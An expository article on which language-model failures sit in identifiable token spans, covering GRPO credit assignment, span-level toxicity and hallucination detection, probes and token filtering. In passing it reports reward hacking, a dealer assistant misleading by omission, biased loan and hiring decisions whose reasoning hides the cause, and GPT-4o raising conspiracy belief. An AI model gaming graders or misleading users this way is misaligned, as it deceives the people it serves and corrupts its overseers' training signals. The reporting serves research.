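# Correcting language model failures at the level of tokens: which faults sit in identifiable spans and which do not

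## What does it mean for a failure to sit in particular tokens?

Large language models can give out private phone numbers, invent dates, use formats that the user has ruled out, mislead, and favour some people over others. Some of these faults lie in a few words that a reader could underline, but a response can also be plainly bad without containing any such words. The difference matters for repair because a training method that changes only the faulty words can't fix a response that has none.

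### How a model writes, and what training changes

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words. Other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In their running example, a model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to each possible next token, simplified to 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" now has 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response.

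Each of these probabilities is conditional: it holds only given the text so far, which includes the user's prompt and everything the model has already written. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. An early token changes the probability of everything after it, and the model cannot delete it, only add more text.

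The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the weights by having the model predict the next token in enormous amounts of web text. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities by continuing the training on a smaller body of chosen material. The model has no stored list of sentences from which an engineer could delete a bad one. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, treat a model as the collection of its next-token distributions, one for every possible preceding text. On that view, the smallest possible repair is to set the unwanted token's probability to zero at the position where it could appear and scale up the others. In the example above, banning "all" raises "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, "your" to 0.27 and "that" to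 0.14, and leaves every other distribution unchanged. Real training only approximates this, because all the distributions depend on the same weights.

Fine-tuning comes in two main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning takes a supplied response and raises the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, a grader scores it, and training makes the tokens of well-scored responses more likely and those of badly scored ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update and tuning based on human preferences as operating at the level of the response. Supervised training provides a target at every position but never labels a token as wrong. Reinforcement learning does provide a negative signal, but usually as one score for the entire response. *Fine-Grained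 Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the conventional arrangement, in which the final token receives that score and every other token receives zero. This gives little indication of where the response went wrong.

### Four scopes of failure

The smallest kind of failure sits in a span, an unbroken run of tokens. Suppose a user asks how to reach a plumbing firm and the model responds: "The office opens at eight. You can call Dana Whitlock on 555-0142." That number is Dana's private mobile; the office line is 555-0100. Such leaks are possible because web data contains phone numbers that filters do not always catch, as Jurafsky and Martin note.

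A failure can also sit in a claim. The sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987, and Germany reunited three years later" is wrong because the wall fell in 1989. The fault is in what the sentence asserts. The date is the easiest place to point to, but the token "1987" isn't wrong in itself, as printing a private number would be.

Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's assistant whether a used car is in good condition. The assistant has the inspection report in its context and responds: "The car has had one owner. It has new tyres. It passed its emissions test in March." Every sentence is true, but the report also records a failing gearbox, which the response leaves out, so the failure belongs to the response as a whole. Psychologists call the use of true statements to create a false impression paltering. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how models present facts when they have a goal to serve, builds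 on research into paltering.

The widest scope is a pattern over many responses. For example, an assistant might choose which of two equally qualified applicants to interview, one man and one woman, and give a sensible reason each time, yet choose the man in 600 of 1,000 such pairs. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured a real case by varying one sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing that sentence changed the decision, the model's written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time, so in most cases even the reasoning contained no passage for a reader to mark.

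### A test of whether a failure is local

Three questions separate the cases reasonably well:

1. Can a second reader mark the span from this response alone?
2. Does replacing only that span make the response acceptable?
3. Did the text before the span still allow an acceptable continuation?

"Alone" in the first question means without other responses to compare. The reader may still consult the prompt and look up facts. In *MisSpans*, for example, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark the false passages in fake news stories, with the real story as a reference.

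A failure can sit in particular tokens even if two readers don't mark exactly the same ones, so the sensible standard is that their markings overlap. Liu and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement with F1, which is 1 when two sets of markings match completely. It was between 0.70 and 0.76 when spans had to be identical and about 0.85 when they only had to overlap. Wu and colleagues had two workers each annotate 300 model answers and found low agreement on exact boundaries but reasonably high agreement on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. *Enoki* (2026), a study of error detection, partly attributes disagreement over boundaries to annotators often marking a phrase that contains the fault instead of the smallest wrong part. If two readers cannot agree even on which sentence contains the failure, it is probably not local.

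| Example | Can a second reader mark it? | Is replacing the span enough? | Could the text before it still have gone well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes, with the firm's listing at hand | Yes | Yes, as far as "555-01" |
| Wrong date | Yes | Only if "three years" changes too | Yes |
| Used car | No | No, the response needs an addition | Yes, right up to the end |
| Job applicants | No | No, there is nothing to replace | Yes |

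The phone number passes, though the third question is stricter than it looks. Zhang and colleagues count a token as negative when the text up to and including it can no longer be acceptable. Both of the firm's numbers begin "555-01", so by that standard the fault starts at the last two digits, if the tokens split there. For simplicity, they mark an undesirable phrase as negative from its first token. They consider this reasonable as long as good replacements begin differently, but the replacement here begins with the same digits.

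The wrong date is a local failure, but it takes up two spans. Changing "1987" to "1989" makes the sentence place reunification in 1992, two years late, because the second clause dates it relative to the year in the first. A reader who marked only the year would leave an error in the sentence.

In the car example, "but the gearbox is failing" could be added after any sentence, so the first token after which the response can't be saved is the one that ends it. An annotator could mark that token, but the mark wouldn't show what was missing. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they collected labels for incomplete answers, so they attached the label to the whole response and asked workers to mark the missing information in the source passages.

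The applicant case fails the test most completely. Replacing the man's name with the woman's gives an acceptable recommendation, but the original was also acceptable, so the fault exists only in the count of recommendations.

### Where a fault shows, where it was decided and where it was learned

The test finds the visible span, the tokens in which a reader can point to the fault, which may not be where the response went wrong. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who the current British head of state is. If its reasoning begins "The current year is 2021", it answers Queen Elizabeth; if the year is "2024", it answers King Charles. A user who sees only the final answer would mark "Queen Elizabeth", the visible span. The deciding token, the position at which the response became likely to go wrong, is "2021". The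 source in training is outside the response, presumably in the large amount of text written before September 2022, while Elizabeth was still queen. Correcting only the name would leave the wrong year in place, where it would cause errors in later answers that depend on it, perhaps one about the prime minister.

Bigelow and colleagues also looked for such positions in real output, by having GPT-3.5 continue its own answers many times from each token. On one factual question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most probable until the 34th token of the response, after which a wrong answer, Mia Sara, became more probable. Some of the forks were punctuation marks. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a fork of this kind in a small Llama model's solution to an arithmetic problem about a birthday. After "There are 4 friends", the model's most probable next token was a comma, and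 the solution that followed left out the birthday host. When "invited" replaced the comma, the solution included the host and reached the right answer. The example is only an illustration, but an annotator would be very unlikely to mark that comma as the mistake.

A deciding token changes the probability of a correct answer but does not guarantee the outcome. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each token of mathematical solutions by sampling 64 continuations from each position. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the miscalculation itself, the number 443. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and reached the right answer. Some failures have no deciding token. In just over half of the wrong solutions by the weakest Llama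 model in the study, the chance of success was never high enough to drop sharply.

In longer tasks, the visible sign of a failure may be text the model didn't write. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's account of training its coding model, describes a model that calls an unavailable tool and gets back the message "Tool not found". Although the message is easier to notice, the tokens that need to change are in the model's call before it.

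A failure can originate in one place in the training data or in many. A leaked phone number may go back to a single web page. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, by contrast, the opening "The professor said that" may often be followed by "he" in training text. Repeated exposure could teach a model to associate professors with men, even though none of those sentences need contain an error. The training data behind a failure can also be about a different subject from the failure itself. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead to harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code. *TAME* (2026) examines which tokens in such narrow training data produce the effect, since the harmful answers themselves would give little indication of which ones do.

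### Local and diffuse as ends of a scale

Many cases, such as toxic language, fall between the phone number and the applicants. Sometimes a single slur makes a text toxic, but often the toxicity depends on a whole phrase whose words are harmless separately. *FORGE* (2026), a method for repairing models, therefore finds the position at which the accumulated text first becomes toxic, then removes the tokens in a short window ending there, one at a time, to measure how much each contributed. The amount of text at fault also varies. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines existing datasets in which people had marked the false or unsupported words in model output. These words made up 3% of the text in one collection of summaries and 47% in another. Differences in annotation rules and models probably explain some of that gap, but marking nearly half of a response does not really locate the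 failure in particular tokens.

Failures with the same name can fall at different places on the scale. Untruthfulness covers both the wrong date and the car with the failing gearbox. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were undecided about. When the instructions allowed it to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they required accurate arguments, only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, and belief still rose by 4.6 points. A reader could have marked the false claims one by one, but Costello and colleagues found that most of what the model told people in favour of the theories was accurate. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion they support. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users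 what they want to hear, varies in the same way. A false "yes, you are right" is much easier to mark than a review of someone's novel that is slightly too kind throughout.

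## Why not simply grade the whole response?

Giving each response a single score is easy because nobody has to find the fault. But the score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem, which follows directly from how reinforcement learning calculates its updates.

### One number for every token

Let R(y) be the score of a response y to a prompt x. Training tries to raise the average score over all the responses the model might write, each weighted by its probability:

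J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The weights affect only P, and by a rule of calculus ∇P = P × ∇log P, so:

∇J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log P(y | x)

This is again an average over the model's own responses, which means that a program can estimate it by sampling some of them. P(y | x) is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The estimate from one sampled response is therefore:

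R(y) × [∇log p(y₁ | x) + ∇log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Each term in the brackets is the change to the weights that would make one token more likely at its position, and the same R(y) multiplies all of them. In practice, training replaces R(y) with the advantage, which is R(y) minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score for that prompt. The baseline makes single estimates of the gradient less noisy without changing the gradient on average. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

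Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the score depends only on the finished response, every token in it, including filler, receives the same advantage.

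Suppose eight users ask how to reach the plumbing firm. Four responses give the office number and score 1, and the other four give Dana's private number and score 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good responses have an advantage of +1 and the bad ones −1. If a bad response is 300 tokens long and only 6 of those tokens are the private number, training also lowers the probability of the 294 correct tokens, including the opening hours and the directions to the office.

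All 300 tokens get the same multiplier, but their scores don't change equally. The effect on a token's own raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the private number's first token had a probability of 0.5 and its other five had 0.95 each, their values of 1 − p would add up to 0.75. If the 294 sound tokens averaged 0.8, theirs would add up to 58.8. A memorised number is especially hard to correct this way because, once the model has begun it, the remaining digits are nearly certain and their scores hardly move.

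### Why it works anyway

Many of those 294 tokens also occur in good responses, which can offset the penalty. If all eight responses begin "The office opens at eight", that opening gets four pushes of +1 and four of −1, which cancel. The private number occurs only in the bad responses, so it gets four pushes of −1. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove the general case in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. With one update per batch and a widely used form of GRPO's objective, training with one score per response is equivalent to giving each shared opening the average score of the responses that begin with it. They also found that shared openings were common in real training runs.

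Once two responses diverge, their later tokens no longer share a context, so the pushes on those tokens don't cancel within the group. Over many samples, though, the average push on a token still reflects how much that token changes the expected score, and it is zero for a token that makes no difference. With right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not the direction of its average push. The response-level gradient is therefore correct on average but noisy. If a harmless token turns up equally often in good and bad responses, its average push after 100 samples is still typically about 0.1 away from zero, and reducing that error to 0.01 takes 10,000 samples. This is one reason to draw many samples per prompt. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more than other methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

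*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total scores needs no more data than learning from a score for each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The method fits step scores that add up to the known totals, and it needs data that cover the relevant situations well enough. The polynomial factors can still be large. In the paper's main bound, the error grows with the number of steps to the power of 1.5, so keeping the bound fixed when the number of steps doubles takes eight times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training may need much less.

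Response-level grading has also worked well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained using automatic checks of its answers and their format, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its developers found that they didn't need a step-level grader. Such graders require expensive labels, and Sullivan and Koller note that they are particularly prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without doing the task better. A score for the whole response is also the natural choice when a response misleads only by what it omits, as the car dealer's does.

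### What the single score costs

Besides being noisy, GRPO provides no training signal when all eight responses contain the fault, because they all score the same and every advantage is zero. Marking the faulty tokens would still provide a signal. This matters for ingrained habits, which may appear in nearly every response.

Penalising whole responses can also make correct ones less probable. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of several mathematics questions, made a single GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Some became barely more probable and others became less probable, even though training had rewarded them. The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly right. One question asked how many of the prime numbers below 30 are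 odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and arrived at 8 instead of 9. Penalising that whole answer also penalises the list of primes, which the correct answer needs.

Deng and colleagues then removed the penalty from the tokens in wrong answers where it most reduced the probability of correct answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO, in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. These gains are modest and the tests are small. Most of the 0.8-point gain comes from solving one more problem on a 30-problem exam. When they removed all penalties, accuracy fell 1.3 points below GRPO's, so penalties are useful if they are applied to the right tokens.

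### Experiments with finer grades

The cleanest early comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language. A toxicity classifier scored either the finished text or each sentence as the model completed it. In the sentence version, the reward was the amount by which the new sentence lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. These rewards add up to the single final reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in where they placed the reward. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards.

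The single-score version was a reasonable baseline. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model estimates the expected score at every position, so the advantage could already vary from token to token. The comparison is limited, however, because the texts were at most 48 tokens long and the same classifier provided both the training rewards and the final measurements.

Wu and colleagues also tested long answers to factual questions. Annotators took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, the same time they took to compare four answers with each other. In an overall comparison, human judges preferred the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Marking where the errors were may not fully explain this difference, because the first model was also trained with separate graders for irrelevance,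 factual errors and missing information. The grader for missing information scored whole answers, yet it predicted human judgements on pairs of answers with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the grader trained on overall preference. Training a grader on a more specific question therefore seems to help even when nobody marks a span.

In mathematics, the natural unit to grade is a step of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* got better results from GRPO by scoring each step than by scoring only the final answer. *PRPO* (2026) combined both kinds of score and raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on a standard test from 61.2% to 64.4%. It warns against using step scores alone, since low scores on early tokens can teach a model to cut its answers short. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the response's advantage as the average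 but gave some tokens more and others less, which beat GRPO in all four settings tested. These results don't rule out response-level grading, but they suggest that finer grades are worth using when they are available and reasonably accurate.

Finer grades can also be used during pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Automatic tools had scored the text in small segments, checking sentences for toxicity and personal data, and lines of Python code for breaches of a style guide. The most successful method overall put a special "good" or "bad" token before each segment in training, then started the model from the "good" token when it was used. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The method worked substantially better with a label for every segment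 than with one for a whole document.

Another of their methods directly lowered the probability of every token in a bad segment. It reduced toxicity considerably but had little effect on personal data or code style, possibly because a sentence containing a phone number consists mostly of harmless words, so even a sentence can be too large a unit to penalize.

### Filtering tokens out of pretraining

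The most extensive recent comparison of token labels with coarser ones, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is also about pretraining. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving everything else, including biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because small models learn too little about those for a useful test. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared dropping whole medical documents with two ways of filtering tokens. Neither token method trained the model to predict medical tokens, but one left those tokens in the text and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

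To find the tokens, Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample using features inside a larger model that respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the training text. With medium-sized models, they varied the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. One would expect this if medical passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

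The gap grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Token labels are harder to get right than document labels, so it matters how well token filtering tolerates labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspect. That also discards harmless text, but larger models learned much of the lost material from what remained, though their general performance suffered somewhat. Precise labels were less essential for training the classifier, since token classifiers trained on labels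 for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters.

For fine-tuning, the result supports the idea that working with small units wastes less good material, and that a classifier can find those units at scale from imperfect labels. But filtering stops a model from acquiring a capability, whereas fine-tuning usually has to change how a model uses capabilities it already has. A filtered token gets a multiplier of zero, so training neither teaches the model to produce it nor makes it less likely. Fine-tuning against a leaked phone number starts from a model that has already memorised the number, and the repaired model must still be able to give out the office line. Deleting everything about phone numbers would prevent the leak, but the assistant could no longer answer the question.

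Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and that those trained with placeholders learned this better than unfiltered models did. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different areas of medicine.

Korbak and colleagues' experiment is closer to a change of behaviour, because their models did learn from the bad segments and the label only steered what they wrote. They also tried adding the labels late, after ordinary pretraining. The models produced 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character when labels were used throughout training, 0.0018 when they were introduced for the second half, and 0.0023 for roughly the last tenth. Segment labels still helped even that late, but the models had more to unlearn and less training left to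 do it.

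## How is the faulty span found and marked?

Training that targets particular tokens needs a grader to decide which tokens to target. People can do this, but they are too slow to label every response during training, so they mostly supply examples for automatic graders to learn from. Automatic graders range from simple text searches to classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

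### Rules and word lists

The simplest grader is a program that searches for a string or a pattern. If the user has banned semicolons, the program finds every one without error. Phone numbers are almost as easy to find, and personal data detectors often start with pattern searches. But a pattern that matches Dana's private number also matches the plumbing firm's office line. To tell them apart, the program needs a list of public numbers.

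Word lists are surprisingly good at finding toxic language. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to mark the words that make online comments toxic. The best system, which combined several neural networks, reached an F1 of 0.71. A list of words that appeared often inside the marked spans of the training data and rarely outside them reached 0.65. Most of those spans were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot", so context seldom mattered.

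The main weakness of word lists is that they mark harmless text. The competition didn't test this because every comment in it was toxic. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) also ran a large ready-made list over comments that raters had judged harmless, and it marked words in 78% of them. If such a list were used as a grader in training, it would penalise many ordinary words.

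### Trained token classifiers

A token classifier is a neural network that reads the whole text and labels each token. It can use context, but its performance depends heavily on the text it learned from. When Schouten and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from Twitter and Gab, it scored 0.75 on other posts from those sites. A classifier trained on the competition's comments scored only 0.43 on the same posts, slightly below the 0.47 of a ready-made word list. This is a concern for fine-tuning, because the model's responses change during training and may come to differ from the examples the classifier learned from.

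A network that recognises bad text may still be poor at locating the bad part. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, trained two networks only to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They then marked the words with the largest attention weights, which govern how much each word influences the network's classification. The network that was better at classifying whole comments was worse at finding the spans, with an F1 of 0.49 against the other's 0.58. A similar network trained on marked spans scored only slightly higher, at 0.59, so labels for whole texts can sometimes replace span labels.

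Hallucinations, statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support, are harder to find because the classifier has to compare the response with something outside it. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) tested several detectors on answers and news summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. These passages made up 5.4% of the characters in the answers and 2.9% in the summaries. A token classifier with 0.4 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.64 on answers and 0.45 on summaries. A Llama model 20 times larger, fine-tuned to list the unsupported passages, reached 0.40 on answers and 0.48 on summaries.

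Yamada and Arase's detector hides each token of the response and measures how easily a network can recover it from the source. It found 83% of the hallucinated text in answers, but only 41% of the text it marked was hallucinated. In a manual check, it misjudged 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, but only 12 of 71 words in unsupported additions. A wrong number, for example, may be hard to catch this way because it resembles the right number in the source.

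### Language model judges

A language model can follow written criteria, search the web and judge whether a claim is true, so it can detect faults that have no typical wording. The usual method is to split the response into separate claims and check each one. Matching a false claim to tokens in the response is harder, because the claim may be worded differently there. For example, a model might extract the claim "Marie moved to Lyon in 1998" from the sentence "Marie, who moved to Lyon in 1998, taught chemistry", which doesn't contain that exact phrase. Some systems therefore do the matching as a separate step. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes one that retrieves background material, detects the false content and then maps it to spans.

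*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a system that trains small token classifiers on labels produced by language models acting as judges. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each of many mathematics problems, and four other models quoted the wrong passages. These judges sometimes reworded or extended the passages, so another model revised each quotation until it matched an exact stretch of the solution, which worked about 98% of the time. Tokens that overlapped a quoted passage were labelled 1 and the rest 0. Averaging the labels over repeated readings gave scores between 0 and 1.

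Judges whose markings agreed with those of stronger models on a small validation set had more weight in the averages. With all four judges, this weighting raised the F1 of the labels from 0.60 to 0.78. Errors on hallucinated tokens also counted more in training, because such tokens are rare.

On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.64, up from 0.10 before training. QwQ-32B, a judge about 50 times its size, reached 0.55, and the strongest judge, o4-mini, reached 0.71. An 8-billion-parameter detector scored only slightly higher than the smallest, at 0.65, but gave fewer false alarms, marking about 1% of the tokens in correct solutions compared with 5%.

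The detectors did not transfer well to every kind of text. The largest one, when trained only on mathematics, scored 0.49 and 0.41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to its training data raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.70. It scored 0.41 on mathematical solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data barely helped.

GPT-5 and o3, rather than people, produced the reference labels in these tests, but human raters gave the mathematics annotations 4.63 out of 5. GPT-5's own markings scored 0.87 against the combined labels, even though half of those labels were its own, so even strong judges evidently disagree somewhat about where a mathematical error lies.

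### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a model has already computed, so it can score each token as the model writes it with almost no extra computation. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. They chose entities over claims because an entity has a clear beginning and end. Checking a claim means waiting for the whole sentence, and one sentence can contain dozens of claims that each need several searches.

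To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in long answers, search the web for evidence and sort them into supported, not supported and insufficient information. The last two both counted as hallucinated. Every token took the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity counted as correct. The probe then computes a probability for each token i:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at that token, from a layer near the end of the model. Training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A more accurate version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, called LoRA adapters.

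The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (error summed over tokens) + ω × (error of the highest score in each span, summed over spans)

The error is −ln p if the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "correct". In the first part, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the others, because there are far fewer of them.

The loss has a second part because a marked span is often longer than the mistake. Suppose a response describes someone as "born in 2002" when the right year is 2005, and the tokens are "born", "in", "20" and "02". The correct phrase begins with the same three tokens, so only "02" is wrong. A good probe might score the four tokens 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. But all four are labelled "hallucinated", so in the first part of the loss their errors add up to 8.4 before the tenfold weighting. Scoring every token 0.9 would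 reduce that total to 0.4, so the first part favours marking "born in" as well. The second part counts only the highest score, 0.9, and gives an error of 0.1. In a correct span, the highest score has to be low, so every score must be low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and can later concentrate on the most informative token in each span.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the version with adapters had 0.90. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Semantic entropy, which uses more compute to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of correct entities, the probe with adapters found 72% of the hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues consider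 this too unreliable for practical use.

The labels are sometimes wrong. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, a system with those error rates would flag about 81 false entities and 142 true ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

Looking for invented entities also misses false claims about how real ones are related, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin." The labelling system sometimes marked the whole clause in such cases, which catches the error but doesn't locate it in an entity. The car dealer's response would probably go unmarked, since everything it mentions is real.

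*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe for answers based on retrieved documents. It runs the same answer through a model with and without the documents and compares the activations, on the theory that the documents should affect supported tokens more. The probe outperformed five other detectors in every token-level test. Its final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. This makes the output more like human annotation, which marks unbroken spans, but may blur the exact position of the error.

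### What annotators agree on

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how far annotators' markings overlap. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The correction for chance matters because faulty spans are short. In the 2021 competition, toxic spans covered about 13% of the average comment. Two people who each marked 13% of the characters at random would agree on about 77% of all characters, so a kappa of 0.55 would correspond to agreement on about 90%.

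Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on toxic spans and found a kappa of 0.61 on 35 of the competition's comments and above 0.55 on all larger samples. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports agreement of 0.55 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. Its annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence, which suggests that some of the toxicity was in particular words and some was spread across the sentence. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a higher kappa of 0.82 for toxic words in Urdu, which could reflect clearer instructions or more explicit insults.

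Some toxic comments end up with no marked span. In the competition data, a character counted as toxic only if most raters had marked it. Schouten and colleagues found no marked span in 6% of the toxic training comments and 20% of the test comments. In the 2022 dataset, which used three raters per comment, about 5,000 of 11,000 comments had no marked span.

Only some of these comments are diffuse failures. One complains, without using an abusive word, that people from Portland are moving to California and ruining the culture. But another contains the phrase "despicable piece of trash", which would have been easy to mark. Raters also disagreed about whether some comments were toxic. In a check with five annotators, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.65 on comments that all five considered toxic and 0.48 on the full sample.

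Annotators also disagree about which spans are hallucinated, even though truth should be less subjective than rudeness. Disagreement was common in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find such spans in 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* explains that the competition's labels preserved some of this disagreement. One set included everything that at least one annotator had marked, and a stricter set included only what more than half had marked.

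Automatic graders do badly on text that has no span to mark. Many systems in the 2021 competition marked something in almost every comment and performed very poorly on comments without a span. A span grader may therefore also mark tokens in a diffuse failure, and training would then change tokens that were not at fault.

### The first wrong token or the whole phrase

Even when the fault is clear, developers have to choose whether to penalise the whole phrase or, by the stricter standard, only the first token that rules out an acceptable continuation. In "born in 2002", that token is "02". Penalising the whole phrase would also make "born in 20" less likely, although the correct answer contains those tokens.

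However, the strict mark can come too late. Suppose a user bans the phrase "at the end of the day". The text is acceptable until "day", because it could still continue as "at the end of the week". By then the model may give "day" a probability of 0.98, so the penalty would hardly change its raw score. The same problem occurs with the later digits of a memorised number. Penalising the whole phrase also discourages the model from starting it, which works well when good replacements begin differently, as Zhang and colleagues assume they do.

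A probe's highest score doesn't settle which tokens to mark as faulty. Activations at the last token of a name reflect the whole name, so the score may peak there even if an earlier token had already made the name wrong.

### Tokens or sentences

Developers also have to decide how finely to distribute the penalty. *MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties on tokens with penalties on sentences in a task where a model uses stored notes about a user. Each note should have no effect on the response, support it in a limited way, or determine an important part of it. If the user asks for a salad recipe, a note about a nut allergy should determine the ingredients and a note about the user's car should have no effect. A language model judge rates how much each note actually influenced the response.

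To connect these ratings to tokens, the method removes the relevant notes and recalculates the probability of every token in the same response:

d = log p(token, with the notes) − log p(token, without them)

TOSS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, also scores tokens by a difference in loss. In *MEMCALIB*, a positive d means that the notes made the token more likely. If the response gives the car too much influence, the penalty goes to tokens with a positive d. If a note has too little influence, the penalty goes to tokens with a negative d. For example, if the response includes walnuts despite the allergy, "walnuts" probably has a negative d, because the allergy note made it less likely. A method that used only the size of d might also penalise "sunflower seeds", which the same note had made more likely.

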